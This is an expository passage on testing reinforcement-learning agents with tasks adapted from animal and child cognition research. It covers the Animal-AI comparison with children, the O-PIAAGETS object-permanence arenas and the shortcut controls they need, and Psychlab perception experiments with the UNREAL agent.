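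The children whom Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues tested did poorly on both string-pulling tasks they played. They were at least six years old, yet a 1978 study by Redshaw found that human infants solve a physical version at around 42 weeks and gorilla infants at around 26 weeks, so the children can hardly have lacked the ability. The researchers suggest that the hook was so large that the children couldn't see the whole scene at once. The food also didn't come steadily closer, as it does when someone pulls a string, and that feedback may matter. These problems could also explain the agents' failures on the same tasks. The best entry in 2019 passed 10 of the 90 tool-use arenas, and the top ten teams averaged 2%.

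### The comparison with children

In 2019, Beyret and colleagues wrote that human performance on the tests was close to 100%. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues checked this by turning 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. They picked the tasks at random from those that ran well in a web browser and used one variant of each.

Of the 107 children who provided at least some data, 59 finished all 40 tasks. The researchers then excluded seven children and 24 AIs for doing badly on level 1, where failure suggested a technical fault or an agent that could not reliably go for food. That left 52 children and 30 AIs. The children watched a two-minute video and could practise for as long as they liked. They played the levels in order from 1 to 10, with twice the AIs' time limit. In a pilot, five adults had failed several tasks under the original limits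 because they were still learning the controls.

Scores run from 0 (no points) to 1 (all available points). The children averaged 0.61 and the AIs 0.34. The table compares them level by level. Its third column gives the chance that a randomly chosen AI outscored a randomly chosen child, counting a tie as half, so 50% means the groups were evenly matched. The last two columns give the percentiles of ironbar and Trrrrr among the children, so an agent at the 97th percentile was near the top of the children's range.

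| Level | Main feature of the tasks | Chance that an AI outscored a child | ironbar's percentile | Trrrrr's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food in an open arena | 35% | 97th | 46th |
| 2 | Choosing the better reward | 43% | 38th | 72nd |
| 3 | Obstacles, including detours and ramps | 3% | 12th | 4th |
| 4 | Penalty zones | 17% | 79th | 75th |
| 5 | Spatial reasoning and supported food | 13% | 33rd | 48th |
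| 6 | Earlier tasks with new colours and shapes | 10% | 1st | 18th |
| 7 | Periods of darkness | 19% | 62nd | 74th |
| 8 | Food that passes out of sight | 5% | 25th | 0th |
| 9 | Comparing amounts of food | 14% | 11th | 11th |
| 10 | Using objects as tools | 25% | 32nd | 21st |

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues found no significant difference between the children and the AIs on levels 1 and 2, and concluded that AI systems had reached human level at basic navigation and food retrieval. That conclusion is too strong for level 1, because they had already removed all participants who did badly on it, including nearly half of the AIs with complete data. This was bound to make the remaining groups look more alike. The children did significantly better on every level except 1 and 2. The gap was widest on level 3, where the AIs had to get round or over obstacles. It was narrower on level 10, but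 only because the children did badly too.

The children's average was also below the average pass mark and far from 100%. At least six children solved each task, so none was impossible, but the tests were harder for people than their designers had assumed. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of mistake anthropofabulation, exaggerating what humans can do when comparing them with other species. The researchers found no significant difference between age groups, although some groups had as few as seven children. Part of the difficulty lay in the game itself. When the researchers sorted the children by their pattern of scores, the groups were associated with how often the children played video games with a joystick.

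The comparison was uneven in other ways. The children could learn from one task to the next, but the AIs could not. The AIs received their speed as numbers, while the children had to judge theirs from the screen. This may be why ironbar and Trrrrr beat the average child on two of the tasks with periods of darkness, since an agent given its speed can keep track of its movement in the dark. The children were also unsupervised, so the researchers could not tell whether a parent or an older sibling had helped.

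### Trrrrr and ironbar

Denys Makoviichuk's agent, Trrrrr, won the competition and ironbar came second. Both learned from images of 84 by 84 pixels using customised versions of PPO. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps and ironbar for 20 million. Makoviichuk built training arenas by hand, trained the agent and watched how it behaved on his own tests. He then changed the arenas or the rewards to correct the problems he saw, and repeated the process.

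One of his changes was a small extra reward for moving vertically, which taught Trrrrr to seek out ramps. This helped in some arenas, but Trrrrr failed both of the level 3 ramp tasks that the children played, while ironbar passed them. In another task, the food had dropped into a hole, and Trrrrr circled on a large ramp without searching for it. The recorded path suggests that the ramp was attracting the agent, though a low score alone could easily be mistaken for a failure to remember hidden food.

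On the 40 tasks the two agents had almost identical averages, 0.490 for ironbar and 0.488 for Trrrrr, which put both at the 22nd percentile of the children. But Trrrrr did better with changed colours, and ironbar did better with food that passed out of sight.

Even the level scores can hide differences between individual tasks. Two of the tasks required the agent to let a green piece of food go by and take yellow pieces first, because the green one ended the episode. ironbar passed the easier version, with the lights on, but failed the harder one, which had periods of darkness. Trrrrr did the reverse. An agent with a general ability to wait for a better reward would probably have passed both. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues think that both successes depended on the exact layout, which is plausible, but two tasks are too few to be sure.

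### Dreamer-v3 and PPO on the published tests

Voudouris and colleagues later trained Dreamer-v3 and a standard version of PPO on the Testbed itself. Training began with one variant of each level 1 task, and each new stage added one variant of every task in the next level. After ten stages of two million steps each, the agents trained for five million more on all 300 arenas, for a total of 25 million steps. The researchers then ran the agents on all 900 tests, including the 300 used in training.

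This should have been an advantage over the 2019 entrants, who had seen none of the tests. Even so, Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th out of 64 and PPO 61st. A hand-coded agent that steered towards food would have placed 27th, and an agent that acted at random 60th. The children's odds of passing a test were 47 times the random agent's, though Voudouris and colleagues describe the children as 47 times more likely to pass. For level 1, their model's estimates imply pass rates of about 5% for the random agent, 24% for Dreamer-v3, just over 50% for ironbar and Trrrrr, and 70% for the children.

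PPO's result is weak evidence about the algorithm itself, since the first- and second-placed agents of 2019 also used forms of PPO, and ironbar had trained for fewer steps. The agents differed in their customisation, the size of their images and, above all, their training arenas. Beyret and colleagues had warned that comparing agents in Animal-AI means comparing algorithms together with their training, so a difference in scores can't be credited to either one alone.

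The training schedule may explain part of the failure. The level 10 arenas appeared only in the last seven million steps, which covered 300 arenas. That comes to about 23,000 steps per arena, or fewer than a hundred attempts if each lasts 250 steps. In a tool-use task, an agent that has not yet learned anything could easily make a hundred attempts without reaching the food once, and would then have no reward to learn from. Voudouris and colleagues say that more training and a better curriculum could raise the scores.

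The competition entries date from 2019 and Dreamer-v3 from 2023, so these results don't show what an agent built in 2026 could do. In 2022, Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues built an agent that combined an object detector, a set of trained policies and learned logical rules for choosing among the policies. It improved on earlier results in several of the hardest categories. Researchers have since tried language models in the arena.

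### What a level score leaves open

Each level is named after one ability, but no task depends on only one. To find food that has rolled behind a wall, an agent has to notice the food, keep track of it, get round the wall and do all this in time. Suppose one agent manages to approach food in 90% of cases, to get round walls in 60% and to keep track of hidden food in 50%. If these successes are independent, it will pass

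0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27%

of the tests. Another agent approaches food equally well, gets round walls in only 30% of cases, but keeps track of hidden food in 90%. It will pass 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 24%. The second agent is far better at the ability that gives the level its name, yet it scores slightly lower. Since the AIs were so weak at detours, their low scores on level 8 are poor evidence about their memory for hidden food. Statistical models can try to separate such abilities by comparing results across many tasks with different demands.

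A fairly good score can also be misleading. The best entries in 2019 passed exactly half of the 90 tests that involve comparing amounts of food. Many of these tests offer a choice between two sides, so an agent that picks a side at random and eats whatever is there would also pass about half of them. The agent that only added up colours passed 41%.

Researchers can use recorded paths to tell a careful agent that ran out of time from one that rushed about at random. To find out which ability an agent lacks, they also need to run it in simpler arenas. If it fails to find food hidden behind a wall, they can remove the need for memory by using an opaque wall short enough that the food sticks out at one end. This may be a better control than a transparent wall, which the detour tasks showed can be difficult for other reasons.

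## Testing whether agents track hidden objects

An agent has object permanence if it behaves as though objects still exist when they are out of sight. Experimenters tested for this before anyone treated it as a separate ability. Zewald and Jacobs, in *Object Permanence*, describe early twentieth-century memory studies in which an animal saw food go into one of several opaque containers and could fetch it after a delay. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget later established object permanence as a separate subject of study through his work with infants.

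### From infants to cups

Piaget found that children develop the ability to track hidden objects in stages during their first two years. *Where's the cookie?*, a study of monkeys, gives the usual ages. Infants begin to search for hidden objects at 8 to 12 months, but if a baby has found a toy under box A several times and then watches someone put it under box B, the baby still looks under A. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error. At 12 to 18 months, children look wherever they last saw the object go, which is enough to solve visible displacement tasks.

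Invisible displacement tasks are harder, and children usually solve them at 18 to 24 months. The experimenter puts a toy in a container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the toy there and shows the child the empty container. The child has not seen the toy behind the screen and has to work out that it is there.

The ages depend on what the child has to do. *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds' Search Performance* describes an experiment that measured only where infants of three and a half months looked. The infants seemed to expect a rotating screen to stop when it reached a box they could no longer see behind it. Searching also takes planning and reaching, so a baby who doesn't search may still know that the toy is there.

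Search errors can also mislead. Dogs make the A-not-B error too, and Yong (2009), in *Dogs and babies prone to same classic mistake*, connects this with their sensitivity to human signals. A dog that goes back to A may have forgotten the move, or it may have taken the experimenter's earlier behaviour as an instruction to look there. If an artificial agent's network is fixed and its memory is cleared between episodes, finding food at A in earlier episodes can't affect what it does next, so the experimenter would have to put all the hidings into one episode.

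Many animal studies use cups. In the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Esther Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007, the experimenter hides a reward under one of three identical cups and the subject gets one choice. The team tested chimpanzees, orangutans and young children. Parrots have taken similar tests, and in 1990 Irene Pepperberg and Mildred Funk reported that four parrots, each of a different species, could solve invisible displacements.

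Researchers disagree about how many animals can really do this. Wrape and Hammonds (2019) discuss a review in which Kelly Jaakkola checked 40 animal studies for two safeguards. One was blinding, which stops the experimenter from giving the answer away, as Clever Hans's questioners did. The other was a control for simple learned associations. Only four studies had both. The animals failed in two of these, and Jaakkola suggested that the animal in a third might have found the object by sensing magnetism. That left one convincing success, although Pepperberg and others disagreed.

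### Dogs and the rotating beam

Dogs do well when they can see where the food goes, but the results for invisible displacement conflict. Fiset and LeBlanc (2006), in *Invisible displacement understanding in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, concluded that dogs rely on visual cues, mainly where the moving container ends up. A dog that searches next to the container will sometimes find the object without having worked out where it is. The review *Now You See It, Now You Don't* concludes instead that dogs can understand invisible displacement.

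How well dogs track hidden food can depend heavily on the test. In one experiment, a rotating beam had a container at each end, and the experimenter put food in one of them while the dog watched. When the containers stayed where they were, the dogs chose correctly 94% of the time. When the experimenter turned the beam 180 degrees, they chose correctly only 34% of the time, significantly below the 50% expected from guessing.

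A score below chance suggests that something was drawing the dogs to the wrong container. After a half turn, the empty container was where the full one had been, and everything else looked the same. After a quarter turn, neither container was where the full one had been, and the dogs chose correctly 82% of the time. They did about as well (81%) when the beam stayed still and their owners led them halfway round it. This swapped left and right from the dogs' point of view, so they can't have been remembering only which side to turn to.

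The experimenter also put up a screen so that the dogs could not watch the quarter turn. Their score fell to 53%, which makes it unlikely that they were smelling the food or reading the experimenter's body language. *What do dogs know about hidden objects?* concludes that, in general, dogs succeed when the task is simple and the surroundings don't give conflicting cues.

But the dogs' better score on the quarter turn also has a simpler explanation. They may have linked one container with food and then watched that container, without representing the food inside it. The half turn had hidden their ability to follow a moving container and the quarter turn revealed it, but neither result settles whether they were thinking of the food.

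### The O-PIAAGETS battery

*Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues, 2022) introduced O-PIAAGETS ("Object-Permanence In Animal-Ai: GEneralisable Test Suites"), a set of tests of whether artificial agents track hidden objects. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) reports that it contains over 13,000 arenas that require object permanence.

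Researchers have mostly used three of its designs:

- **Cup arenas** adapt the three-cup task. Food falls behind one of three walls, and the agent has to choose which of three ramps to climb.
- **Grid arenas** extend the same idea to 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. The agent watches from a large ramp as food falls into one of the holes.
- **Chick arenas** adapt experiments on newly hatched chicks. Food rolls away from the agent and ends up behind a wall on the left or the right. In some versions the lights go out while the food is still in the middle, so the agent doesn't see which way it goes. When the lights come back on, only one wall may be big enough to hide it.

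Each design has matching control arenas in which the food stays in view. The cup controls have transparent walls or none, and the grid controls have shallow holes. If an agent succeeds without opaque walls but fails with them, it can climb the ramps and will pursue the food, so its difficulty must come from the food being hidden. The versions with no walls are probably the better control, because agents in the 2019 competition often drove into transparent walls.

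The arenas also vary in how long the food stays hidden (up to four seconds), how many places it could be, how far away it is, how big it is and which side it is on. Some have ramps, platforms or death zones, and the walls come in many colours. Longer delays and more hiding places should make the task harder for an agent that relies on memory, but wall colour should make no difference.

### One trial and the shortcuts that would pass it

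Suppose the food in a cup arena falls behind the left-hand wall. Once it lands, the agent sees the same view of the walls as it would if the food had fallen behind the middle or right-hand wall. To get the food, the agent has to cross to the left ramp, climb it and drop down the other side. In some versions, it also has to avoid a death zone as it crosses. The agent can't climb back out, so it fails the trial if it chooses the wrong ramp.

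Success on this trial alone is weak evidence that an agent tracks hidden objects, because an agent that climbed a ramp at random would find the food a third of the time. Several simple rules would also work here or in similar arenas.

| Shortcut | Where it succeeds | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left, or repeat moves that earned a reward in training | Arenas with the food on that side | Put the food in each place equally often |
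| Go to the nearest wall | Arenas with the food behind that wall | Put the food behind a more distant wall |
| Go to the largest wall | Many chick arenas | Use walls of equal size, as in the cup arenas |
| Turn to face the food as it disappears, then drive straight ahead | Cup and grid arenas, if the agent is free to turn | Hold the agent still until the food is out of sight |
| Go to the place where the food was last in view | Cup and grid arenas | Turn off the lights before the food changes direction |

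An agent that turns to face the food is using the direction of its body to keep track of where the food is, so it needs no record of the food in its network.

A more sophisticated rule is to go to the last place where the food was visible, which the agent has to remember. But this works only if the food is still close to where it disappeared. It fails in a chick arena with a period of darkness, where the agent last saw the food in the middle and the food is now behind a wall at the side. The shortcut that works best in these arenas, heading for the largest wall, doesn't help when there are three equal walls or holes in the floor. This is why Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recommend using the designs together.

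An agent could still pass most arenas of all three kinds without tracking the hidden food, by going to the largest wall if one stands out and otherwise to the last place where it saw the food. An experimenter could detect this rule by making one wall in a cup arena much larger than the others and dropping the food behind a smaller one.

Of the 1,830 arenas with hidden food in the 2024 study, 1,512 were cup arenas, 192 were grid arenas and only 126 were chick arenas. An agent that could climb and steer perfectly but always went where it last saw the food would pass all the cup and grid arenas, which make up 93% of the total. Burden and colleagues built two synthetic agents that followed this rule, and their statistical model wrongly classified both as having object permanence. Researchers should therefore report the score for each design separately.

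### Children, trained agents and hand-coded rules

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues tested 30 children aged 4 to 7, two learning algorithms, a hand-coded agent and five types of random agent in the three kinds of arena. Like the earlier hand-coded agent for foraging, this one reacts only to what is in view and remembers nothing. The researchers would therefore count a score as good evidence of object permanence only if it was higher than the scores of both the random agents and the hand-coded agent.

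The researchers trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 on five curricula each, which gave ten trained agents. Agent 1 of each type trained only on basic tasks, for two million steps. Agent 2 also trained on 300 control arenas, and agent 3 on all the control arenas. Agent 4 had the same training as agent 2, and agent 5 the same as agent 3, but both also trained on 300 arenas with hidden food. The longest curriculum, for agent 5, lasted ten million steps. Each agent then took 4,202 tests, including arenas from its own training.

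The children came to a laboratory in Cambridge with a parent or guardian. They watched a video that asked them to help "Farmer John" collect apples and avoid lava. They then practised on 11 easy arenas as often as they liked, before playing 38 arenas with hidden food using a small hand-held controller. Half of the children played the 38 arenas in reverse order, and all of them could take a break and collect stickers after every ten arenas.

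The table shows the percentage of arenas each group or agent passed. "Visible" refers to the control arenas and "hidden" to those that require object permanence.

| | Basic | Cup, visible | Cup, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Hand-coded agent | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
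| Random agents | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Dreamer 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 43 | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| Dreamer 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO 1 | 75 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| PPO 2 | 35 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO 3 | 37 | 6 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| PPO 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
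| PPO 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence. They limit their conclusion about the trained agents to the settings and curricula they used.

The hand-coded agent is a useful check on the tests. It has no memory, so it should do much worse when the food is hidden, and it does. In the cup arenas, it reaches visible food 42% of the time. If it climbed just as well when the food was hidden but chose one of the three ramps at random, it would pass about 14% of the tests (42% ÷ 3), and it passed 11%.

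In the chick arenas, however, the hand-coded agent still passed 49% of the tests with hidden food. Many of these tests can evidently be solved without remembering anything, perhaps by driving around until the food comes into view. Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 did significantly better than the random agents on the same tests, but passed only 21% and 25%. Without the hand-coded agent for comparison, a reader could easily mistake those scores for early signs of object permanence.

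### Which failures are informative?

The trained agents' failures in the cup arenas are almost no evidence about object permanence, because none of these agents passed more than 7% of the controls, where the food was in plain view. Agents that could not reliably get to visible food would probably fail to get to hidden food even if they understood that it still existed.

The grid arenas are more informative. Dreamer 3 passed 70% of those with visible food and 6% of those with hidden food, but it had trained on all the visible arenas and none of the hidden ones, so part of this gap may come from practice. Dreamer 1 is a fairer test because it had trained on neither kind. It passed 44% with visible food and 4% with hidden food, while PPO 1 passed 28% and none. Both agents could often handle the ramp and the holes, but they lost track of the food once it was out of sight.

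A small gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden arenas is evidence of object permanence only if the agent does well on both. Dreamer 4 passed 27% of the visible chick arenas and 25% of the hidden ones. The children's scores on the two kinds were also close, but higher. An agent that ignored the food and always went left would show the same small gap as Dreamer 4.

More training often made the agents worse. Dreamer 1 passed 80% of the basic tasks, but the other Dreamer agents passed between 9% and 18%, well below the random agents' 34%, even though all of them had trained on those tasks. The later stages of training may have overwritten what the networks had learned earlier. On hidden grid arenas, Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 scored 6%, against 3% for the random agents. This difference could be due to chance, because the researchers trained only one network for each algorithm and curriculum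 and did not correct their p-values for the large number of comparisons.

The children's results have weaknesses too. The children played only one visible-cup arena, so their 47% there is a weak basis for comparison, and it did not differ significantly from their 61% on hidden cups. Their overall scores rose from 68% at age 4 to 86% at age 7, but only three of the children were 7. Children normally solve even invisible displacements by the age of two, so most of the mistakes probably came from the game and its controls. The real difference between the children and the agents in tracking hidden objects may therefore be larger than the difference in their scores.

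### What would a pass show?

In a cup arena, the walls the agent sees when it chooses give no clue to where the food is. An agent that passes many trials, with the food equally often in each place, must have kept some information from earlier. If the experimenter has held the agent still, that information must be stored in the network. This is a representation in a modest sense, since the network stores a record of something the agent can no longer see, and the agent acts on that record.

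An agent can learn to keep a record of where hidden objects are through ordinary training. In *Towards mental time travel*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021) placed an agent in front of three identical boxes. An object jumped out of each box in turn and went back in. After the lids closed, the agent had to turn around, and it then earned a reward for going to the box that held a particular object.

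The researchers compared agents with three kinds of memory. Agents with an LSTM, a standard design that compresses the past into a fixed set of numbers, could not learn even the shortest version. Agents that could look back over a window of recent moments learned the short version but stayed near chance on the long one, which had a 30-second delay after each object. Agents with a new design, which stores the past in chunks and looks up the relevant ones, mastered the long version as well. A failure to find hidden objects may therefore come from a network's memory design, and a different design may fix it.

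The successful agent remembered which object was in which box, but it had trained on this task and may have learned only to match an object's name with a position in the room. Sliding the boxes into new positions after the lids close would test this, much as the rotating beam moved the dogs' food. An agent that had stored a position would go to the object's original position, while one that was tracking the object would follow its box.

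If an agent trains on hidden food, it may pass the tests by learning a habit that fits those arenas, without tracking the food. If it trains only on visible food, as Dreamer 1 and PPO 1 mostly did, it has little reason to learn to remember food it can't see, so failure is unsurprising. Comparing it with infants is also unfair, because they see things disappear and reappear all day. It would be better to train an agent on one kind of hiding and test it on another, for example by training it on cups and testing it on chick arenas with a period of darkness. In the 2024 study, agents 4 and 5 instead trained on 300 hidden-food arenas sampled from all three designs.

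Much of the other work on hidden objects uses recorded video. *Learning Object Permanence from Video* (Shamsian, 2020) describes a network that learns to predict where an object is, even when it is being carried inside another object. This is close to Piaget's invisible displacement, but the network is trained directly to report a location and never has to decide to search. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* that tests of single skills can't detect whether a system can combine them. Researchers do part of the task for a system when they supply information it would otherwise have to extract, as they do with the rays in Animal-AI.

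*Out of Sight, Not Out of Context?* (Ravi, Sarch and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models that take in both images and text. The models answered questions about pairs of objects that never appeared in the same frame of a first-person video, such as where one object lay in relation to the other. The models were 28% behind people. A model could give a wrong answer because it had lost track of an object, or because it remembered both objects but misjudged the direction between them. Asking the same question about two objects in a single frame would help separate these explanations, as the visible arenas do in O-PIAAGETS.

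## Psychlab: visual search and other laboratory tests of perception and memory

An agent in the Animal-AI arena can fail a memory test because it can't climb a ramp. In Psychlab, the agent stays in front of a monitor, so an experimenter can test what it sees or remembers without also testing how well it moves around. Psychlab runs inside DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D worlds based, according to *DeepMind Lab* (2016), on the engine of the video game Quake III Arena. Agents that already play in those worlds can take Psychlab's tests without being modified.

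### The simulated room and its eight tasks

The agent can look anywhere, including at the floor or the sky, and its whole view shifts as it turns. A trial begins when it looks at a red cross in the middle of the monitor. Pictures then appear, and the agent answers by turning its gaze, much as monkeys do in laboratories that track their eyes. People take the same tests using a computer mouse. Experimenters write new tasks as short scripts that place pictures on the monitor, set timers and specify what happens when the agent's gaze enters or leaves a picture.

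Leibo and colleagues described eight tasks, all versions of well-known experiments in psychology.

| Task | What the subject does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Visual search | Finds a target among other items | Attention |
| Change detection | Compares two displays separated by a delay | Short-term visual memory |
| Continuous recognition | Reports whether each picture in a series has appeared before | Memory for a growing list |
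| Arbitrary visuomotor mapping | Learns which response goes with each picture | Memory for pairs |
| Landolt C identification | Reports which way the gap in a ring faces | Seeing small or faint shapes |
| Glass pattern detection | Picks the display in which dots form circles | Seeing overall form |
| Random dot motion | Reports which way most of the dots are moving | Seeing motion |
| Multiple object tracking | Follows several identical moving circles | Attention to several objects at once |

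The agents tested in 2018 didn't understand language, so they couldn't read instructions as people can and had to learn each task from rewards, as monkeys do. Leibo and colleagues tried penalizing wrong answers and giving small rewards for steps such as looking at the cross, but this made learning slower and less stable, so they rewarded only correct answers.

### How the staircase sets the difficulty

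A test that is too easy or too hard reveals little, so Psychlab adjusts the difficulty as the subject goes along. Psychologists call this method an adaptive staircase. Suppose the subject is at level c, where level 1 is the easiest. Psychlab picks one of three kinds of trial, each with the same probability:

- **Base trials** are at level c.
- **Advance trials** are one level harder, at c + 1.
- **Probe trials** are at a level drawn at random from 1 to c.

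At level c, a subject moves up a level if it gets at least 75% of c advance trials right, and moves down a level if it gets less than 50% of c base trials right. Each decision therefore uses more trials at higher levels. An agent that guesses between two answers has a 25% chance of moving up from level 2, where it must get both advance trials right, and about a 14% chance from level 8, where it must get at least six of eight right.

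Probe trials ensure that the agent still sees easier levels as it advances. When an agent is at level 5, for example, 40% of its trials are at level 5, 33% are at level 6, and about 7% are at each of the four lower levels. This gives the experimenter data on every level the agent has reached and keeps the agent practising what it learned first, which a neural network can otherwise forget.

Each episode lasts three minutes, or 10,800 steps at 60 steps per second, and begins with the staircase reset to the easiest level. The staircase serves as an adaptive test for people and as a curriculum for an agent that is still learning, because harder trials rarely appear until the agent can do the easier ones. Some tasks adjust two things at once, such as the size of a shape and its contrast with the background.

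### Why a threshold is more informative than a mean reward

Mean reward depends on both accuracy and speed. In three minutes, an agent that completes 100 trials and gets 60% right earns 60 points, and so does one that completes 60 trials and gets them all right. The staircase makes mean reward even harder to interpret, because a better agent faces harder trials.

Leibo and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against difficulty. The resulting curve, called a psychometric function, is usually S-shaped, with accuracy near 100% for easy stimuli and near chance for very hard ones. The threshold is the difficulty at which accuracy reaches a chosen value, such as 75%, which is halfway between chance and 100% when there are two possible answers.

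A threshold is in the units of the stimulus, so other people can apply it to their own tasks. If a robot has to read symbols eight pixels high, an engineer can rule out an agent whose threshold is twelve pixels. The engineer could not do this with an average score of 60 points per episode. A flat curve means that changing the stimulus in that way did not affect the agent's performance.

### Small rings and patterns of dots

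The agent in these experiments was UNREAL, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues published in 2016. It processes images of 84 by 84 pixels with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. The network's output goes to an LSTM, which gives the agent a form of memory. UNREAL learns from rewards and from extra training tasks, such as predicting the next reward.

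Leibo and colleagues compared the agent with one person, an experienced observer who was also a co-author of their paper. Vision studies often use very few observers, but results from a single observer can't show how much people differ, and this observer presumably knew what each test was for.

Eye tests use the Landolt C, a ring with a gap, to measure acuity, the ability to make out small details. UNREAL's accuracy fell as the ring shrank, along an S-shaped curve like the observer's. But UNREAL had worse acuity, even when the observer's image was also limited to 84 by 84 pixels. Those pixels must have contained enough information to find the gap in smaller rings, and UNREAL failed to use it, so the number of pixels in an agent's image is a poor guide to how well it sees. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the network may lose detail when it shrinks the image between layers.

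UNREAL was also less accurate than the observer at moderate contrasts but more accurate at the lowest ones, which a single average would not have shown.

In a Glass pattern, each dot in a random scatter has a partner a short distance away. If all the pairs lie along circles with the same centre, people see rings. The subject has to tell this pattern from a random one as the experimenter adds more stray dots. UNREAL did about as well as the observer, and both reached 75% correct when the coherence of the pattern was around 0.5. UNREAL's poor acuity may have made it misjudge individual pairs, but such errors matter less when the subject can combine information from many pairs.

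Neither UNREAL nor the observer could reliably find the rings when each pair had one white dot and one black dot. This shared failure is a more specific similarity than a shared success. It may arise because both begin by detecting short streaks lighter or darker than the background, and a white dot beside a black one doesn't form such a streak. If so, the similarity concerns an early stage of vision and is little evidence of similarity in later ones.

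### Larger targets and an artificial fovea

In another experiment, the letter E appeared in one of two places and UNREAL had to look at it. UNREAL learned the task much faster when the E was large. In a related experiment, a large lure drew UNREAL away from a better reward.

Leibo and colleagues attribute the faster learning with larger targets to the convolutional network. Because the network uses the same filters everywhere, training adds up the corrections from every part of the image that is relevant to the reward. A larger object covers more of the image, so the total correction is bigger and the agent learns faster. This is plausible, but a large target may also be easier to look at by accident, which would bring more rewards early in training. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing the size of the letter while keeping the area that counts as a hit the same.

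This result led Leibo and colleagues to imitate the fovea, the small area at the centre of the retina where the human eye sees most sharply. They rendered a larger image and discarded most of its outer rows and columns while keeping more of those near the middle. If (0, 0) is the centre, pixel (u, v) of the reduced image is pixel (σ(u), σ(v)) of the original, where σ grows faster and faster with distance from the centre. Objects in the middle therefore take up more of what the agent sees, and the network doesn't have to change.

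The Psychlab researchers tested the artificial fovea on laser tag, where players tend to keep their opponents in the centre of the view. The program rendered the game at 168 by 168 pixels, then reduced it to UNREAL's usual 84 by 84 with the centre enlarged. UNREAL scored higher on all eight laser-tag levels with the fovea than without it. This improvement in games unrelated to Psychlab is good evidence that the laboratory tests had found a real weakness. It is weaker evidence that size explains the weakness, because the fovea made opponents both larger and sharper. Enlarging the centre of an ordinary 84 by 84 image, with no extra detail, would test the effect of size alone.

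### Three tasks at chance

UNREAL never got above chance on random dot motion, change detection or multiple object tracking, where most people can track four or five circles at once. Leibo and colleagues concluded that UNREAL has considerable difficulty combining information over time, even though its LSTM should allow this.

UNREAL's results on change detection fit a failure to work out what the task was at least as well as they fit a poor memory. An agent with a poor memory should do fairly well with few objects and short delays, and worse with more objects or longer delays, but UNREAL was at chance for every delay and every number of objects. Leaving both displays on the screen together would remove the need for memory, and if UNREAL still failed, memory could not be the main problem.

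The way monkeys learn the motion task also suggests that UNREAL may have needed more gradual training. In 1992, Kenneth Britten and colleagues taught macaques the task in four stages. The monkeys learned to look at a central point, then at a single target, then at a single target while dots moved on the screen, and finally to choose between targets by the direction of the dots. UNREAL began with the full task. Leibo and colleagues say that a similar curriculum might work for agents.

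### How people search a display

A pink bar among blue ones seems to pop out and is easy to find, however many blue ones there are. This is a feature search, because one feature, such as colour or orientation, is enough to identify the target. In a conjunction search, only a combination of features identifies the target. For example, a pink vertical bar among pink horizontal bars and blue vertical ones shares its colour with some bars and its orientation with others.

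In a conjunction search, people take longer when the display contains more items. DeepMind's *Open-sourcing Psychlab* puts this set-size effect at about 50 milliseconds per extra bar. In 1980, Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade explained the effect by proposing that people register simple features across the whole scene at once, but have to attend to items one at a time to combine their features.

Their theory also makes a prediction about displays without a target. Suppose a person takes 50 ms to inspect each item and stops on finding the target. With N items, the person will inspect (N + 1)/2 on average if the target is there, and all N if it isn't. For 32 items, this gives

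50 × (32 + 1)/2 = 825 ms with a target

50 × 32 = 1,600 ms without one

Search time should therefore rise about twice as fast when there is no target. In humans it does rise faster without a target, but the ratio varies. In one large dataset from Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, it was 2.8 to 1.

A set-size effect doesn't prove that people inspect items one by one. They might instead process all the items at once with a limited capacity, so that each extra item slows the processing of the others. People can also narrow the search, for example by considering only the pink items.

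### Equal accuracy, different reaction times

Psychlab has three versions of the search task, in which the target differs from the other items in colour, in orientation or only in the combination of the two. UNREAL and the human observer were both close to perfect on all three, so accuracy alone didn't distinguish them. The observer's reaction times didn't depend on the number of items when colour or orientation alone identified the target, but they rose linearly with it when only the combination did. UNREAL's reaction times didn't depend on the number of items in any version.

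Leibo and colleagues expected this because UNREAL's network does the same amount of computing at each step whether the monitor shows two bars or twenty. The agent's reaction time could rise only if it took more steps on crowded displays, for example by looking from one item to the next, which it never needed to do.

The flat line rules out an item-by-item search that takes extra steps, but it does not show what UNREAL did instead. UNREAL practised extensively, so it may have learned a single detector for one combination of colour and orientation. Such a detector would be useless if the experimenter announced a new target before each display. DeepMind's summary that agents seem to have only parallel mechanisms is also too broad for a result from one agent.

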